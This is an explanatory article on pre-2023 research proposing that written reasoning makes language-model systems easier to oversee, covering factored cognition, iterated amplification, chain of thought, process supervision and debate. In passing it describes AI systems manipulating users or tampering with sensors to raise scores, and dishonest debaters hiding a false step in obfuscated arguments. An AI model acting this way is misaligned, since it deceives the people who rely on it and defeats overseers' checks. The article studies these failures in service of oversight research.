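# Pre-2023 proposals that natural-language reasoning makes language-model systems easier to oversee

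## What was the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Between about 2018 and the end of 2022, several researchers in AI safety argued that an AI system is easier to supervise if it does its work in written language. Such a system produces sentences on the way to its answer, and a person or another program can read them and flag problems. Most machine-learning systems of the time instead turned an input into an output through long runs of arithmetic that nobody could follow.

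The groups behind the proposals included Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement of MIRI's project, said he personally had little hope for plans that rely on AI systems having readable thoughts. He wanted evidence on whether such thoughts were possible at all. Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025), a group with members at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, restated the idea for newer models and recommended more research, while calling the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

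### Language models and the text they write

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Developers train the model by running a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights) over an enormous body of text and changing the weights to improve its predictions. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these runs.

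The prompt is the text that the model starts from, which may include a question, instructions and a few examples. An ordinary prompt with examples pairs each sample question with its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, each example also includes the reasoning steps between the question and the answer, and the model tends to write out such steps in its own response.

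Because the model adds each token to the text and then reads the whole text again, anything it writes becomes input to its next step. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a Transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, has a fixed number of layers and so does a fixed amount of computation before it must produce an output, however hard the question. They proposed a scratchpad, where the model writes intermediate results before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 and 7 give 6 with a carry of 1. It then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1, writes 8 on the next line, and gives the answer, 86. Because the carried 1 is written in the text, the model can read it there instead of having to keep it in the network's temporary numbers, and a person can read it too.

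Stated reasoning is the text that a language model writes before its answer or action and presents as the steps that lead to it. A chain of thought is stated reasoning in one continuous series of steps. Developers obtain it by prompting or training the model.

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a plan and a command, such as a web search. Ordinary code runs the command and adds the results to the text, and the model reads all of it before writing its next command. In the simplest designs, the agent carries information from one round to the next only as text.

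### Why training on final results worried safety researchers

The usual alternative is end-to-end training, which adjusts all parts of a system together to raise a single score for the final result. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* uses the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has three networks. One turns the board into an internal description, one predicts how that description changes after a move, and one estimates how good the position is and which move to play. Training adjusts the three networks jointly so that they win games and their outputs are consistent with one another. Nothing forces the middle network to represent the board in a way that anyone would recognise, even though the design appears to contain a model of the world that a person could inspect. The networks are named for what the designers had in mind, which may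 have little to do with what they compute.

This hardly matters for a board game, since winning is exactly what the designers want. It becomes a problem when nobody can write down the right score. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks that are too big for one person to judge and whose results may take years to arrive. Developers then use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually tracks what they care about. The paper's example is user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard to raise that number may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Ought extended this concern to more capable systems, for which the easiest way to get a good score might be to tamper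 with the sensors or corrupt the institutions that do the measuring.

Evaluators cannot detect this from scores alone, because a system that helps its users and one that manages their opinion of it may receive the same ratings for a long time. In a spring 2018 talk for Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller traced the difficulty to the system's decision process. A system is aligned if it directs its work towards the tasks people intend it to help with. He argued that this depends on what the system is trying to do, which training on results leaves "unobserved and only implicitly controlled".

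An engineer also cannot learn a network's reasons just by reading its weights, which are only numbers. The field of interpretability tries to work out what those weights compute. Stuhlmüller expected interpretability tools to help diagnose failures, but doubted that they would be enough unless developers could also use them in training. MIRI (2021) supported Circuits, the interpretability work led by Chris Olah, and described its own project as less ambitious. That project would have the network output readable intermediate steps, without trying to interpret its internals.

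That project, the Visible Thoughts Project, shows the contrast on a single task. Some language models already ran text adventures, in which the player types an action and the model, as dungeon master, writes what happens next. In MIRI's version, the model would first write notes to itself. For example, it might note that a shout came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that the player's companion recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The model would then write the next piece of story, and the notes would join the history that it reads at the following step. An operator could read and change the notes. If changing a note changes the story in a sensible way, the model is relying at least partly on the notes.

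The difference between a model that writes notes and MuZero is one of degree. The model is still a neural network, and its computation between one token and the next is as opaque as anything in MuZero. MIRI conceded this, and Ought placed all systems on a spectrum, with neural networks always some way towards the end where systems are judged only by their results. Written steps divide the opaque computation into shorter stretches, with text to read between them.

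### The claim as four premises

Oversight means checking an AI system's work, by people or by other models, in order to correct or stop it. Put carefully, then, the claim is that stated reasoning makes oversight easier, and it rests on four premises:

1. The system does its important reasoning in text.
2. The text is faithful: it reflects what actually produced the answer.
3. An overseer can judge the text.
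4. The arrangement survives further training and commercial competition.

The claim is comparative. Stuhlmüller said that building a system from reasoning steps that people endorse was "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a much better place to start. An overseer who catches half of the bad reasoning is better off than one who sees none. Still, all four premises must hold to some degree, and the proposals differ considerably in how they try to ensure each one.

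The main argument for expecting the reasoning to appear in the text extends the point about fixed layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a complicated enough computation will not fit into the network's internal numbers, so part of it has to come out as written tokens. The speaker added that in experiments, models often fail when told to keep a piece of information out of their chain of thought. The argument covers only long computations. A model might need to write out an elaborate plot, but a small bias towards telling users what they like to hear could probably pass through the network without appearing in the text.

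Ought wanted to guarantee the premise through the design of the system. Its approach, factored cognition, splits a hard task into small subtasks, each solved and checked without knowledge of the whole. A worker receives a written question and has perhaps 15 minutes to answer it. If a different person handles each question, no one can carry unwritten reasoning from one question to the next. MIRI hoped to train a model to write down its thoughts, using examples in which human authors had written down theirs. In iterated amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, only the source of the training signal stays open to inspection. A person answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of the model, and the model then learns to predict the combined answer. The visible breakdown into smaller questions serves only to produce training data. The finished model may solve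 the task in a different way, which Christiano and colleagues considered an advantage because handling a problem whole can be far more efficient.

Faithfulness is a separate matter, since a model can write out a good derivation of an answer that it reached by other means. In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. They added that the chain suggests how the model might have arrived at its answer, and that fully explaining the computations behind the answer remained an open question. Later readers have tended to remember the phrase without this caveat. MIRI's plan included a rough check, since an operator could edit the thoughts and see what happened in the story. Tamera Lanham proposed in 2022 to make models reason in text and to use that text for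 oversight, and in July 2023 she posted work on measuring faithfulness directly.

This premise is also the most harmful one to get wrong. A convincing account that has no bearing on what the model did falsely reassures an overseer, whereas an overseer who finds nothing of interest in the model's writing at least knows that there is little to go on.

Even if the text is faithful, somebody still has to judge it, which can be hard because it requires expertise or because there is too much to read. Ought (2018) hoped to avoid the need for expertise by dividing problems into small pieces that were nearly free of context, so that people who did not know the big picture could supervise them. Whether interesting problems can be divided this way was an open question that Ought set out to study. MIRI asked only that an untrained observer who had read the thoughts be able to predict how the story would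 develop in the near term. It estimated that a single adventure of 1,000 steps would come to about 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. No one will read that much for every task a system performs, so in practice other models would have to do most of the reading, and the overseer would have to trust those models as well.

The last premise is that a readable system will stay readable when its owner tries to improve its performance. Ought had good reason to be optimistic, but it acknowledged that developers can almost always improve a system on any single measure by training it end to end. They start with a sensible breakdown of the task, but as they adjust every component to raise one overall score, the components soon stop meaning anything on their own. Computer vision and language processing both moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones that were much better. Ought hoped that good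 enough methods for supervising steps would weaken the temptation to train end to end, and that an early accident with advanced AI would convince everyone else to resist it. In April 2022, it thought it was still undecided which approach would win out. The word "fragile" in Saxe and colleagues' verdict three years later refers to much the same worry.

### Dates

Some of the researchers listed below did not set out to make AI safer. Nye and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, wanted models that were better at arithmetic and reasoning, and they mentioned the readable steps as one of several benefits. MIRI mainly wanted the reasoning to be readable. It guessed that visible thoughts might also make models more capable, but said that this was not the goal.

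- March 2018: Ought (2018) published a review of the technical background to factored cognition; Stuhlmüller's talks followed in April and May.
- October 2018: Christiano and colleagues published iterated amplification, with experiments on five toy algorithmic tasks.
- 29 November 2021: MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, after trying it privately in mid-2021; by the end of May 2024 it had shut the project down.
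- 30 November 2021: Nye and colleagues released the scratchpad paper.
- 28 January 2022: Wei and colleagues released the first version of the chain-of-thought paper.
- 6 April 2022: Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*.
- 3 August 2022: Lanham posted "Externalized reasoning oversight".
- September 2022: Ought released a Python library and a tutorial for language-model programs (ordinary code that calls a language model many times, each call doing one defined step), both of which appear in Ought's *Factored Cognition*.
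- December 2022: *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, could already list several variants of chain-of-thought prompting, with scratchpads as a forerunner.

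## How was factored cognition meant to make difficult work checkable?

A person who cannot answer a hard question can often name smaller questions whose answers would help. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagined a woman with a machine that answers every question exactly as she would if she also had the machine. When she gets stuck, she passes part of the problem to what is in effect a copy of herself, who can pass on part of that part, and so on without end. The process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano called it his best precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment", and also a pretty problematic one.

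One reader replied that more than one machine might fit the definition. In the extreme case where the woman just repeats whatever the machine tells her, any machine fits, whatever answer it gives. Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth avoids this problem because the copies at the bottom have to work alone.

Ought gave a numerical example. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the tree has about a million workers, who together work about 250,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. Nobody could hire that many people for one question, so the scheme needs a model to do the copies' work.

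### One round of iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues train a model, X, to imitate a human expert, H, who has several copies of X to help. They call the expert and the copies together Amplify(X). Four processes run side by side:

1. The expert takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert answers the original question, and the program saves the whole transcript.
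2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what the expert would do, both in choosing subquestions and in writing the final answer.
3. H′ takes the expert's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions. This spares the expert's time.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, so that it learns to give in one go the answer that H′ and several copies of X reached together.

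At first X answers at random, so it can't help the expert, who can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. The expert can then rely on X for easy questions and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a model imitating a person assisted by the previous model is imitating a tree of depth two, and that with enough repetition a single model should become equivalent to a big HCH tree.

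One of the 2018 paper's toy tasks works this way. The model X is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where one item ends up after, for example, 32 shuffles. The expert asks X where the item is after 16 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position would be after another 16. X learned the 16-shuffle answers from 8-shuffle answers, and so on down to a single shuffle, which anyone can look up.

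The model trained by amplification learned all five toy tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with known answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert per task. But the "expert" was a short hand-written algorithm, because the right way to split each task was already known. Christiano and colleagues said the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

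### A question split into a tree

Their example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A quick human judgment could be far from the best one, and data on how such systems turn out arrive about ten years late. A simplified version of their breakdown looks like this:

- Which of the two designs is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of riders does each serve well or badly?
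    - How many people will use it, and does it have room for them?
    - How often will the service be late or unavailable?
  - Which costs less in total?
    - What will construction cost?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What will maintenance cost over time?
    - How much disruption will the construction cause?
  - What could go wrong with each?

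For the construction estimate (the figures here are invented), one worker finds that comparable lines cost about $200 million per kilometre. Another reads the plans and reports that the new line is 12 kilometres long. A third sees only those two answers and writes "$2.4 billion". A checker who knows nothing about the city can confirm the multiplication in seconds, and a different checker can look up the comparable lines. The person at the top weighs a few short answers, which takes value judgments, such as how much to spend now to save on repairs later. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn to make these judgments too.

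Now suppose that two of the 12 kilometres run under a river. Nobody asked the second worker about tunnels, so the report doesn't mention them. Each worker answers their question correctly and every step passes its check, but the estimate is far too low. The mistake is in the choice of questions, and only someone who knows both the route and the price of tunnels is likely to notice it.

### Ought's experiments with people

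To find out how often such failures happen, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions in late 2018, each with seven to ten volunteers from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, the volunteers answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. A web app called Mosaic gave each person one small workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

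A parallel experiment, Relay, did not use the tree structure. Participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. They solved four of the 40 problems in 281 attempts.

Ought had more success where it was already known how to break a task down completely. Derek Elkins, an engineer there, used a question-and-answer system to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny formal language that can express any computer program. After he worked through two small examples by hand, the system could evaluate every further expression by reusing his steps. So small, local steps are enough for any computation in principle. Ought still needed evidence that people could find such steps for questions in ordinary language, and at the end of 2018 it judged that this seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".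 It described the sessions as exploratory and suspected that they hadn't yet reached the core difficulty.

In the next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), participants judged answers instead of producing them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, each backed by a few short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the case. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence for it. Ought reasoned that an argument is only as good as its weakest step, so it accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

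The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 24 of which were true. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges had | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations (about four steps) | 91% | 42% | 69% |

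These figures overstate how well the method worked. Several people judged each step, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row. The best setting for the full arguments used the estimate of nearly the most sceptical judge at each step. With a more ordinary setting, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought concluded that the method can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but is brittle, because judges disagreed so much. Ought also could not show that the longer arguments did better than the shorter ones, although the scheme depends on depth being useful.

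Under the ordinary setting, the method accepted nine false claims. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists, supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature people in their twenties. A reader of the whole review could tell this from scattered remarks, including one that a character is a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation could show it. In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that part of the claim had no supporting evidence, which is hard to notice when they see only the evidence presented.

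### Summarising books with models

A year and a half later, OpenAI tried recursive decomposition with language models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A fixed program cut the book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. For each task the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, because a passage from late in a book makes little sense without what came before it.

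People wrote example answers for individual tasks in the tree and chose the better of two attempts by the model, which was then trained on those answers and choices. No reward passed from one task to another, so the model was not rewarded for a poor passage summary that happened to improve the final result. The labellers never had to read the book, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting data on whole-book summaries without the tree would have cost over 50 times as much per example. An overseer could also trace a suspicious fact in the final summary through the tree to the original page.

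About 5% of the books got a summary that matched the quality of human-written ones. The other summaries were usually sensible but often left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, the best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* from a version trained only on human demonstrations spends two sentences on a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, but doesn't mention the election that made Obama president. The detail about Laura may well have belonged in the summary of its own passage, but at each higher level the model had to choose whether to keep it without access to the book.

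The project was fairly encouraging as a test of checkability, since labellers supervised work on texts they had not read. It did not test the harder half of factored cognition, working out how to split a task, because a program did all the splitting and summarising is a task that splits well. Wu and colleagues called it an open question how many other natural tasks split well.

### How errors add up

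Mistakes at one level of a tree can carry into the level above. In the 2018 toy experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of recursion because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers below it. Wu and colleagues found that more training on passages at the lowest level also improved the summaries one level up.

Suppose an answer depends on 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. For the whole answer to have a 90% chance of being right, each step would need about a 99.5% chance.

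Checking each step recovers much of the lost accuracy. If a checker catches four out of five wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and sends rejected steps back for another try, then an accepted step is right about 99% of the time and the whole answer is right 81% of the time. If instead three workers do every step independently and the majority decides, the whole answer is right 86% of the time. With five workers, this rises to 98%.

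All of this depends on workers making *different* mistakes. If one question in a hundred is worded so that everybody gets it wrong, voting can't raise the accuracy of 20-step answers above 82%. Ought's judges had a shared error of this kind, since on average they rated most claims, even false ones, as more likely true than not. Being stricter causes a different problem under a weakest-link rule, because a checker who wrongly rejects 5% of good steps will reject 64% of sound 20-step arguments.

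Real tasks can tolerate more error than this arithmetic suggests. A somewhat wrong maintenance estimate might not change which transit design ranks first. A group can also keep trying when somebody can test the final answer, as with a programming puzzle, but factored cognition was meant for questions where no such test exists.

### Can people split hard problems at all?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a deliberately one-sided 2022 post that the whole approach was hopeless. He saw HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and said real bureaucracies do badly even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because coordinating people and defining who passes what to whom are difficult and scarce skills. In his example, a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows contracts usually produce a worse one together than an owner who is also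 an expert in contract law would write alone. A participant in Relay had told him that people spent their minutes catching up on the notes and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who was also sceptical of HCH, thought the comparison with companies was hasty. He pointed out that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to people having different interests, and copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

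Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that he had predicted Relay's poor results in writing before anyone played. He thought ten minutes was too short to take in someone else's half-finished work, and would have been more hopeful about 30. He added that a company has to train every new employee in its procedures, but the designers of a system built from one model can work out an elaborate procedure once for every copy to follow. Wentworth accepted this point, and said that if so much depends on it, people should be testing such procedures on humans now.

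Relay is weaker evidence than Wentworth made it out to be, because passing notes down a line differs from splitting a question into parts. The SAT sessions did use a tree, and there the group took roughly twelve times as long as one person, or more. Iterated amplification could tolerate that inefficiency, because Christiano and colleagues only need the expert and the copies together to do better than a single copy by some margin, perhaps 10%. It could not tolerate a problem that gets no easier when split, and Wentworth's point that one such subproblem can spoil every answer that depends on it is hard to answer. Nobody in the exchange had shown, on a task of real difficulty, either that splitting works or that it fails.

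He also worried that somewhere in a huge tree, a worker would return a compelling but false message. Because someone at each level above has to choose what to pass up, convincing messages would be passed further up whether or not they were true, even if everyone involved was honest.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Two years before Wentworth's post, researchers studying debate had identified a more precise version of that worry. In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides who won. Researchers hoped that any false argument, however long, would contain a false step, and that the honest debater would lead the judge to it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested this on physics problems, using human debaters and judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument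 whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, though neither knew which step was wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors and argues in two steps that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these steps must be false. The honest debater would have to find the factors to say which, and that is far beyond any known computer.

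The same trick works in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater then has to defend each assertion using a new statement. To defend "A", the debater picks an unrelated B and asserts both "if B, then A" and "if B implies A, then A". Both are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The debater defends "if A, then F" the same way with another new statement, then repeats the process for each new assertion. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, and a judge who examines a step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

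This is much worse than the 20-step example, where errors occurred at random and better workers would produce a better answer. Here, more than 99.9% of the steps are correct, but the conclusion is still false because the debater has put the error where nobody knows to look.

Barnes and Christiano expected that judges could learn to distrust the RSA argument because its structure looks odd, but the physics arguments resembled honest ones. Both were long and collapsed if any one of many steps failed, so the judge saw much the same debate either way, with one side vouching for a complicated argument and the other insisting that it contained a mistake somewhere. A reader suggested a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough, because an expert often recognises a bad approach from having solved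 many similar problems and cannot turn that feeling into steps that a layperson could check.

In reply to another question, Barnes explained that iterated amplification has the same weakness. A tree may contain subquestions that the model cannot really answer, and an overseer cannot always tell such a tree from a sound one without unpacking all of it. An overseer can therefore trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn them. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind.

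*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) attributes the difficulty to length. A computation that is short for a model can require so many steps, when broken into ones a person could judge, that the model could never write them all out. Any practical scheme therefore has to explore only a small part of the tree, and natural ways of doing so run into obfuscated arguments. In June 2025 researchers published prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid this problem. One early reader praised the mathematics but saw little reason in it to change anyone's view of whether obfuscation threatens decomposition in general.

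## Why did Ought supervise process, and what did its language-model programs achieve?

Obfuscated arguments are a problem for trees far larger than any that people had built by 2022, and Ought's were small. Ought had moved from volunteers to language models and was writing programs to answer questions about research papers. The programs used a few kinds of step, each designed by a developer. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained why Ought supervised process. They said the post contained almost no new ideas, and credited any that were new mainly to Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher who tested part of the argument later that year.

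### The same product built in different ways

Ought described a spectrum from process-based supervision, which evaluates a system's steps, to outcome-based supervision, which evaluates its final results. It gave examples of products that a company could build at either end.

| Product | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | One neural network picks documents, and developers adjust it until users rate the results highly | The process-based design, but user ratings decide how much each consideration counts | Separate networks answer questions such as "Is the author an expert in this field?", and the engine combines the answers |
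| Question answering | A network learns to turn questions directly into answers | The process-based design, but the system learns whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers | One network writes search queries, another picks out relevant extracts, and another shortens them, each trained on human examples of its own job or feedback on it |

Ought cited WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, as an example of the middle design. An overseer can read such a system's search queries, but training favours any query that usually leads to answers people like. It might strongly favour a query that turns up only pages agreeing with the user.

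People already rely on process when nobody can check the result. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools by the layer of sediment around them, and the layer by the magnetism of its minerals. Ought thought reviews of scientific literature worked the same way. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements would specify the kind of iron and the benefit, search for studies, discard the badly run ones and those on people unlike themselves, and summarise the rest. If no studies were left, they would broaden the question and search again. The reader trusts the summary because each step makes sense.

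### Why not train on results?

Many tasks have no results to train on. For example, nobody can score a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects for decades. Ought wanted AI to help with long-term forecasts, policy and alignment research. It feared that training on results would favour tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. It called its aim "better differential capabilities", meaning that AI should improve at important tasks with slow feedback, relative to other tasks.

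Another of Ought's examples shows a drawback of supervising steps. An outcome-based business adviser learns from profits which trades, product launches and hires turn out well. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating them. It would miss a profitable decision if no supervisor could see in advance why it was good.

Ought's other reason for supervising process was that a system has nothing to gain from tampering with a final score that isn't used to train it. A system could still game the ratings of individual steps, because training on them can favour steps that only look good to the rater. But the rater sees the whole of a small task, and the component isn't rewarded for what happens months later, so there is much less room for an elaborate deception.

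### What must be true for "safety by construction"?

Ought headed this part of its argument "Supervising process is safety by construction". The text underneath is more careful. If people understood the role of each component, and had built it on good arguments that it would fulfil that role, then "we may be able to avoid this failure mode". For that to work, several things must be true:

- Somebody can state the component's job without mentioning the system's final score.
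- There are grounds for expecting it to do that job on new inputs as well as on the ones somebody has tested.
- It does nothing else. A summariser that also slips hints to the next component has a role that nobody gave it.
- The jobs add up to the whole task. In the transit example, every worker did their job, but nobody's job included the tunnels.

Ought compared the ideal of process supervision to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. The comparison fits language-model programs poorly because, although the purpose of each call to the model is easy to state, the evidence that individual calls work still comes mostly from outcomes. For example, the main evidence that a model judges relevance well is that it has done so on past examples.

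Ought aimed to keep the opaque parts of a system small. It thought a model was most dangerous if it could hide extensive knowledge from people, comparable to whole branches of science that they couldn't follow. A component with little computation and memory of its own has less opportunity to do this. That is a sensible argument for lower risk, but the phrase "safety by construction" implies more. The argument also weakens as models grow, because every call runs the entire model, however small the question.

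One reader of the post doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they become more complex. The reader expected it to be easier to predict the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment than the failures of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Software can also search automatically for inputs that make a trained network fail, which helps developers guard against them. The reader concluded that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome.

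This is probably right for a task with a sound automatic score, such as chess. But Ought was concerned with tasks where a system can score well without doing what was intended, and knowing what a system was optimised for is less helpful there. The point about thousands of lines of code is harder to answer, because readable steps are of little use if a developer can't find the one that went wrong.

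### How a language-model program works

In September 2022, Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source Python library, with a tutorial called *Factored Cognition Primer*. Ought (2022) said it wanted to make it easier for others to contribute to process-based supervision.

For each step that needs judgment, the code in a language-model program assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns some text or the probabilities of a few fixed answers. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the code controls exactly what each call sees. One program that Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, build up piece by piece answers a question about a research paper:

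1. Code splits the paper into paragraphs.
2. For each paragraph, a separate call sees that paragraph and the question, and has to say whether the one answers the other. Code records the probability of "Yes".
3. Code sorts the paragraphs by this probability and keeps the top three.
4. A last call sees only those three paragraphs and the question, and writes the answer.

The tutorial runs this on a trial that gave antibiotics to young children in Africa, using a question about the study population. The opening paragraph gets a probability of about 2%, and a later one gets 47%. The answer is that the children were 1 to 59 months old and "weighed at least 38", where the text breaks off. Checking the three paragraphs would show whether they lacked the full weight or the last call failed to copy it.

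Another program implements a small version of Christiano's recursive question-answering. When GPT-3 was asked in a single call how creatine affects cognition, it replied that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. The program instead had the model write subquestions, answer each in a separate call, and use those answers as background. The model then replied that the evidence is mixed, and with another layer of subquestions its answer became "inconclusive". These later answers sound more responsible, but none of the calls consulted any studies. The breakdown shows which claims the answer rests on, but the reader would still have to check them.

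The tutorial also has the model check reasoning. In its example, Beth bakes eight dozen cookies and 16 people share them, so each gets six. Given only the answer "6", the model put the probability that it was correct at 7%. With the reasoning included, this rose to 32%. When the model judged the four steps separately, it gave them 76%, 57%, 51% and 83%, though all four were correct. Their product is 18%. Stuhlmüller and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to consider how anyone could become confident in an answer under these conditions.

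ICE records each program run as a trace, a tree of function calls that a developer can expand in a web browser. Clicking on a call shows its inputs, output, code and exact prompt, with text the program inserted into the prompt shown in a different colour. A table lists all calls of one kind side by side, which helps when a program has made hundreds. A person can also answer the prompts in place of the model.

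### "Did this paper use a placebo? If so, what was it?"

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports how Ought used ICE during 2022 to improve programs that answer questions about papers. Ought would start with a very simple program, run it on papers with known answers, look through the traces for the step that failed, improve that step and repeat.

One task was to read a randomised controlled trial and identify what placebo it used, if any. A placebo imitates the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants don't know which group they are in. Researchers who review trials want to know this because comparing a treatment with a placebo usually gives stronger evidence than comparing it with no treatment.

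The starting program had two steps. A small ranking model picked the paragraph that best matched the question, and a version of GPT-3 answered from that paragraph alone. The program answered incorrectly for 14 of the 48 trials, missing a placebo each time. The errors came from the choice of paragraph, which contained no evidence of a placebo in ten cases and mentioned one without fully describing it in the other four. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, the ranking model chose a passage about secondary results that mentions "the placebo group", but the detail that this group received a 5% dextrose solution was in another paragraph. A better prompt for the answering step could have helped with at most four of the errors.

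The improved program approaches the question in two ways, through the groups in the trial and through each paragraph separately. This is a simplified trace for a trial in which communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania received either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo:

| Step | What it sees | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank paragraphs (model) | Two paragraphs at a time, and the question of what groups the trial had | Paragraph 12 is more relevant than paragraph 7 |
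| Name the groups (model) | The most relevant paragraphs | Azithromycin; placebo |
| Describe each group (model) | The paragraphs most relevant to that group | One gets the antibiotic, the other the same liquid without it in an identical bottle |
| Look for a placebo (model) | The names and descriptions of the groups | Yes |
| Could participants tell which group they were in? (model) | The same names and descriptions | Yes |
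| Combine the last two answers (code) | "Yes" and "Yes" | Unclear |
| Look for a placebo in each paragraph (model) | One paragraph | Yes for one paragraph, unclear for another, and so on |
| Combine the paragraphs (code) | All the answers about single paragraphs | Yes |
| Final answer (code) | "Unclear" from the groups, "Yes" from the paragraphs | Yes |

The final answer is correct, but a developer who opens the trace can see that the analysis of groups returned "Unclear". One level down, they can see that the model correctly named and described the groups and recognised the placebo. The error came in the next step, where the model answered that participants could tell the groups apart, although the description it had just been given mentions an identical bottle.

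Reppert and colleagues found that whenever the program identified a group that looked like a placebo group, it also decided that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and returned "Unclear". The improvement came almost entirely from reading paragraphs one at a time. The analysis of groups, which they had designed after noticing how they read papers themselves, contributed almost nothing. The final program was right about 98% of the trials, so its score would never have revealed this, but the traces did. This is good evidence for ICE and a reason not to assume that the steps that make sense to people are the ones that improve accuracy.

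### How much did the programs improve?

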